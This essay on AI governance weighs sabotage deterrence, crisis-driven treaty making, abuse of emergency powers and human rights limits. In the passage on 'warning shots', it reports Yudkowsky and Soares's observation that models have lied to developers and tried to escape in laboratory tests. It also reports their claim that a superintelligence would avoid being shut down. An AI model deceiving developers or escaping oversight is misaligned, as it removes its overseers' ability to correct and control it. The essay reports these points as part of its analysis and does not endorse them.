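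Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to gain decisive power. Let *L* be the harm it would suffer if that happened, and *C* the harm it would suffer as a result of sabotaging the rival. Sabotage benefits the government on average when *qL* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 times *C*, a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough, and most attacks at that level of suspicion would be mistakes. Because war between nuclear powers would make *C* enormous, governments might demand much stronger evidence in practice, but then the threat of sabotage would be less believable.

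Deterrence also depends on the same observations as a treaty, but has no inspectors to make them. A country that expects an attack will hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground, so its rivals will know less about them and become more suspicious. An accident by an AI agent could look like the start of a sabotage campaign. In a November essay quoted by VOA, Wang himself wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Sabotage might delay such a system, but destroying a data centre would not remove it if the weights had already been copied elsewhere.

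The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 show another drawback. Israel and the United States seriously damaged the sites, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for uranium they had been measuring until a few days before the attacks began.

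## Whether emergencies lead to good rules or to abuse of power

Some people who want global AI rules think only a scare like the Cuban missile crisis would get the US and China to act. But governments have also used emergencies to silence critics, start unrelated wars and keep powers they had promised to give back.

### A crisis as an opening

The fullest hopeful account comes from Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding coordination on frontier AI close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models. A crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish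 for a crisis, and they call their own approach second-best.

The team read the existing research, interviewed crisis experts in 2025, and compared three past crises that differed in scale and in how governments handled them.

Central banks and finance ministries responded to the 2007–08 financial crisis with bailouts, guarantees and emergency lending. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and a new Financial Stability Board began monitoring risks to the whole financial system. Regulators agreed on Basel III, which set stricter capital rules for banks. They also began to score the largest banks on the damage their failure could do. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

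The WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for coordinating a response across countries.

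COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and perhaps 19 to 36 million by estimates of excess deaths. Governments improvised separately, competed for vaccines and argued over the virus's origin. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as the failure that AI governance must avoid.

They conclude that the financial response succeeded because four conditions held at once: the harm hit all the major powers, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and officials had enough authority to act quickly. The table applies three of these conditions to their cases and to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they published.

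| Crisis | Did it hurt the major powers alike? | Did people agree on the cause? | Was an institution ready? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Largely | Yes | Yes | Financial Stability Board, Basel III |
| WannaCry, 2017 | The harm was random | Yes | In Britain, but not internationally | Little |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but they blamed one another | Not on its origin | The WHO, without powers of enforcement | New health rules with few enforceable duties |
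| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No, the attacker and main victim were American | Broadly, within weeks | No | Voluntary texts and an unfinished US–China channel |

### Tools to keep ready

Because the opening would be brief, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now and keep them until a crisis makes them acceptable. Each draft would set core duties in advance, include separate parts that states could select to suit the event, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Crossing an agreed red line, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, would activate a particular part. International organisations could also write procedures that need no treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a market collapse caused by AI.

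National AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, would have formal duties in a crisis and provide experts for joint response teams. Developers would install "circuit breakers" that interrupt dangerous outputs and kill switches that pause a whole system. Governments would run scenario exercises and prepare to investigate the causes of incidents jointly. The November outages showed why such investigations matter, when a cabinet secretary blamed AI for failures that included a badly fitted router.

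The plan requires states to settle the core duties of a dormant treaty in advance, but they can't agree on those duties today. The paper argues that governments negotiate more freely over a draft that nobody yet has to sign. That is probably true of incident reports and technical assistance, but much less so of inspections inside Chinese or American data centres.

### What three cases can show

Three cases can show that a crisis sometimes leads to new rules and suggest why, but not how often this happens, because the team did not draw them at random from all crises. The financial crisis met all four conditions and COVID-19 met hardly any, so the comparison also cannot show whether agreement on the cause mattered more than ready institutions, or whether one condition alone explains the difference in outcomes.

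The paper's best example of a text drafted in advance also weakens its claim about crises. American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before states adopted it at Kigali in 2016. The draft was useful, but it was patient diplomacy that led states to adopt it, with no sudden disaster beforehand.

The financial case is also a weaker precedent for a treaty than it seems. Basel III has no legal force of its own. It works because national regulators, who already supervised banks, wrote it into their own rules. Frontier AI has few such regulators, so standards written after a similar crisis would have hardly anyone to apply them.

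If the four conditions are right, an AI failure that froze banks in New York and Shanghai on the same day would have a good chance of producing cooperation. The crisis that supporters of global rules fear most, the escape of a dangerous system from one country's laboratory, would be much less likely to do so, because that country's rival would have someone to blame.

### Warnings that teach the wrong lesson

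Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a warning would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that models have already lied to developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. People once expected such behaviour to alarm the world, but it met "a collective shrug" because each incident was only a little worse than the last and so was no longer news.

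They also expect people to draw the wrong lessons from clear disasters. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could reply that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence.

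Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical evidence is COVID-19. Many experts thought the virus might have leaked from a laboratory, and even a small chance of that seemed reason enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Most such research continued, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Their other example is the invasion of Iraq, a country largely unconnected to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some American officials had already wanted to remove Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

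Engineers can learn from a disaster if they understand what failed. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to particular wires and materials and to the pure oxygen in the cabin. AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the Iraq example supports both views of emergencies. If officials with a plan can use a shock to start an unrelated war, officials with a different plan could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Like Chatham House, they think preparation determines what a crisis produces. But Chatham House thinks comprehensive rules are out of reach for now, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier development without waiting for a further warning.

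Waiting for a crisis works only if a survivable warning comes before an irreversible disaster, governments understand it correctly, and they then choose a suitable response. If each step had a 50 percent chance, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of success would be one in eight. Good preparation might raise the chance of each of the last two steps to 80 percent, but it would not make the warning more likely to arrive in time, so the overall chance would rise to about one in three.

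### The months after July

The Hugging Face attack is an early test of both views, and it drew responses from governments and companies. American legislators proposed a kill switch within days of OpenAI's admission. By late November the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, 32 states had backed the Norway–Finland call, and six American companies had promised outside audits. Some developers asked for a slower pace, the opposite of the reaction Yudkowsky and Soares imagined.

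But no government appears to have enacted a new binding rule on frontier AI because of the attack, although nearly five months have passed. After Chernobyl, states adopted two conventions in about that time. The nuclear negotiators had existing guidelines to build on, which supports Chatham House's argument for having drafts ready. ControlAI's speed also supports it, since the group already had a plan and had a bill before the British Parliament by 8 September.

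The July attack killed nobody and mainly damaged one company, so the comparison with Chernobyl is not quite fair. By Chatham House's criteria, the attack was unlikely to produce global rules. But anyone can explain away a failure afterwards by saying that the crisis was of the wrong kind. The criteria would be more convincing if someone used them to predict how governments will respond to the next incident.

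### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 percent for the same countries and years, so the estimate depends considerably on the method of analysis. The 2019 version also compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

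Troubled countries declare more emergencies, so comparing years under an emergency with other years can make emergencies look more harmful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracy erodes in 8 percent of troubled years and 3 percent of calm ones, whether or not anyone declares an emergency. If 80 percent of the years under an emergency are troubled, the rate of erosion in those years is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 percent. If only 20 percent of other years are troubled, their rate is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 percent. Erosion is then 75 percent more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies have no effect. Researchers can adjust for a war or a recession, but they can't easily measure what a leader was already planning.

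Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the effects of an emergency from the ambitions of the leader who declares it. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the presidency more power. He had already been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years, so the emergency probably let him pursue an existing ambition further and faster.

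*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression, and harsher populist politics. It tentatively finds the last two more likely. If that is right, a new agency with permanent access to everyone's AI use could do more harm than an emergency declaration that expires after a month.

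Natural disasters allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because governments do not cause earthquakes. Across 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive larger emergency powers, even after allowing for the number of people affected. The pattern did not depend on whether the government had declared an emergency, so something else about those countries may explain it, but it does not support the idea that larger emergency powers save more lives.

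Leaders also break the rules that govern emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali collected 853 declarations and judged 115 unlawful, or about one in seven. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies with domestic causes, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. This is a reason to keep the list of grounds short when drafting an AI trigger.

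### What COVID-19 measures did

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to compare governments facing the same threat at the same time. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked breaches of democratic standards in 144 countries, such as discriminatory measures or limits on the media. It found no relationship between these breaches and reported COVID-19 deaths in 2020. This does not mean that lockdowns failed, since a government can impose a strict lockdown lawfully. Governments that censored the press may also have hidden deaths, which would make their true record worse than the reported one.

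Most democracies did fairly well during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 22 of the 30 countries with only minor breaches by July 2021 were democracies, while 30 of the 44 with major breaches were autocracies. The number of countries with minor breaches or none rose from 48 in the second quarter of 2020 to 83 a year later. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, mostly in the first few months, while twice as many took place on schedule.

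These results suggest that early panic caused much of the damage in democracies and that institutions then recovered. They are less reassuring about countries where democracy was already weak. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites several studies that found the pandemic sped up an existing democratic decline in countries such as El Salvador and Hungary, and others that found no lasting harm elsewhere in the European Union.

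Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) find in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. One possible explanation is that such countries have more detailed rules to break and independent judges who rule against governments that break them. A dictator with unlimited legal powers can do great harm without breaking any rule, so counting unlawful acts is a poor way to compare democracies with autocracies.

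The same two economists found in *This Time is Different?* (2022) that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media, and that many used ordinary executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Governments that find a formal procedure for AI emergencies too strict can likewise use another law, much as Washington used export controls to take Fable 5 offline.

### America's permanent emergencies

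In 1973 a Senate committee discovered that four national emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis 40 years earlier. According to Becky Little at History.com, the discovery led to the National Emergencies Act, which ended all four and set the one-year limit on new ones.

The expiry date on US national emergencies has had little effect. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists its latest renewal as November 2025, which would be the 46th. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total of 48 emergencies, though other counts differ by a few. Most provide the legal basis for sanctions, and many of those sanctions have broad support. The number of emergencies shows that they have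 become an ordinary tool of government, but not that each is an abuse.

Presidents have also begun to declare emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to an analysis reported by The Spokesman-Review (2025). Donald Trump declared that many in his first month back in office.

Emergencies are easy to renew because the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. If each renewal has probability *r*, an emergency lasts 1 / (1 − *r*) terms on average. A one-year emergency therefore lasts an average of 20 years if the chance of renewal is 95 percent, and two years if it is 50 percent.

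Emergency powers might make emergencies more likely. Rooney (2017), in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, argues that they give leaders a reason to invite crises. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point in 1952, when the Supreme Court returned the steel mills that President Truman had seized. He warned that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

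### Calling AI a security threat

A leader can create an emergency by describing a familiar problem as a matter of survival. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed this idea, called securitisation, in the 1990s. In their theory, a person with authority claims that something threatens the existence of a nation or another thing that people value. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can take measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or rule by decree. The theory concerns the claim's effects, and it applies whether or not the threat is real.

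Securitisation can be useful: British ministers who framed COVID-19 as a security threat gained resources they could not otherwise get, according to research that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. But it also narrows debate, because people who question the measures appear to be gambling with lives and officials classify the evidence. Security agencies also take over from regulators who know the subject better. Wæver himself usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

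Calling AI a matter of survival can support opposite policies. Sanders calls AI a national emergency because he sees a threat to humanity, and he wants development to stop. Trump, who writes that whoever wins AI wins, wants to go faster to protect American power. A politician who persuades people that survival is at stake can't be sure which policy they will choose. If campaigners get an emergency declaration to slow AI down, it might instead put the military in charge of speeding it up.

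A government could also take control of frontier models in small steps. It might order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the public, then let its own agencies keep using the model for defence. It could forbid the company to discuss the model's abilities, and renew the order each year because a rival was building something similar. None of these steps would require bad intentions. Some of this has a precedent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department let selected American institutions use Mythos again before the general public regained Fable 5.

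A reasonable case exists for government custody of the most dangerous models, since few people would want a private company to keep a nuclear weapon. But a government with sole use of the best system for hacking or surveillance would have a strong reason never to end the emergency. Mengesha and colleagues include the concentration of power among the AI crises for which governments should prepare. An emergency law should therefore separate the power to stop a model from the power to use it. Officials who shut down a system would not be allowed to run it themselves, except in tests that outsiders could check.

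### What human rights law requires

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows derogation, a temporary and lawful departure from some of a state's obligations during an emergency. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must proclaim it officially. Measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, so each must be necessary, proportionate, and limited in duration, area and scope. They must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The government must tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it is restricting and why, and must tell them again when it stops.

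Even in an emergency, states may not derogate from certain rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, protection from retroactive criminal punishment, and freedom of thought and religion.

These limits are sensible, but they would restrain governments less in an AI emergency than they appear to. The Covenant protects people, not companies, and contains no general right to property, so a government could probably close a data centre without a derogation. It would have to justify cutting off the internet, searching private messages or stopping researchers from publishing under the Covenant, but the ordinary rules on privacy and free expression allow some restrictions of this kind even without an emergency. Article 4 also does not bind China, which never ratified the Covenant.

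States must notify the UN when they suspend obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but compliance was poor during COVID-19. In spring 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency, and far fewer notified the UN that they were suspending obligations. An AI mechanism could improve on this by requiring any state that used emergency powers after an international declaration to publish each order, its legal basis and its end date.

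### Safeguards that have worked

Expiry dates work best when someone other than the person or body that declared the emergency decides whether to renew it. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 percent. But in March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, so these limits did not apply. A minister could extend the state of disaster every month without a vote, and it stayed in place for two years.

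Parliaments have had the clearest success in checking emergency powers. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The constitution obliged him to comply, and he did before dawn. In the United States, by contrast, the president can veto such a vote, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency on the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, although the president can declare an emergency alone.

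Requiring parliament's approval in advance has worked less well. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that countries with two-chamber parliaments had more unlawful emergencies, perhaps because leaders who expect to lose a vote sometimes skip it. Parliaments also defer to governments. France's parliament repeatedly extended the emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015, and in 2017 it wrote several of the powers into permanent law.

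Courts are slower but can set lasting limits. During the pandemic, judges in many democracies made governments withdraw or weaken their measures, including some useful quarantine and testing rules. The US Supreme Court took eight weeks to rule on Truman's steel seizure and about a year to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. But in 1944 it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, mostly because it accepted the military's account of the danger. Judges would face the same temptation to defer to the government over a classified report on a frontier model, so they would need their own technical advisers and access to the evidence.

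An AI order might end before a court could hear a challenge. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the one reported lawsuit ended when access returned. It makes sense to let a shutdown take effect at once, require a hearing within about a week, and allow the court to rule even if the government has already lifted the order. Waiting for a judge during an attack could do far more harm than a mistaken shutdown of a few days.

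The international official who declares an AI emergency should not be able to extend it alone. After the first 14 days, a panel of states could vote on each renewal, with a larger majority required each time and no veto for the country that hosts the developer. National parliaments would keep the right to end their own governments' measures at any time. Governments tend to choose the law with the fewest limits, so these safeguards should apply to any order that shuts down or takes over a frontier model in a crisis, including one that a minister issues under export rules without using the word "emergency".
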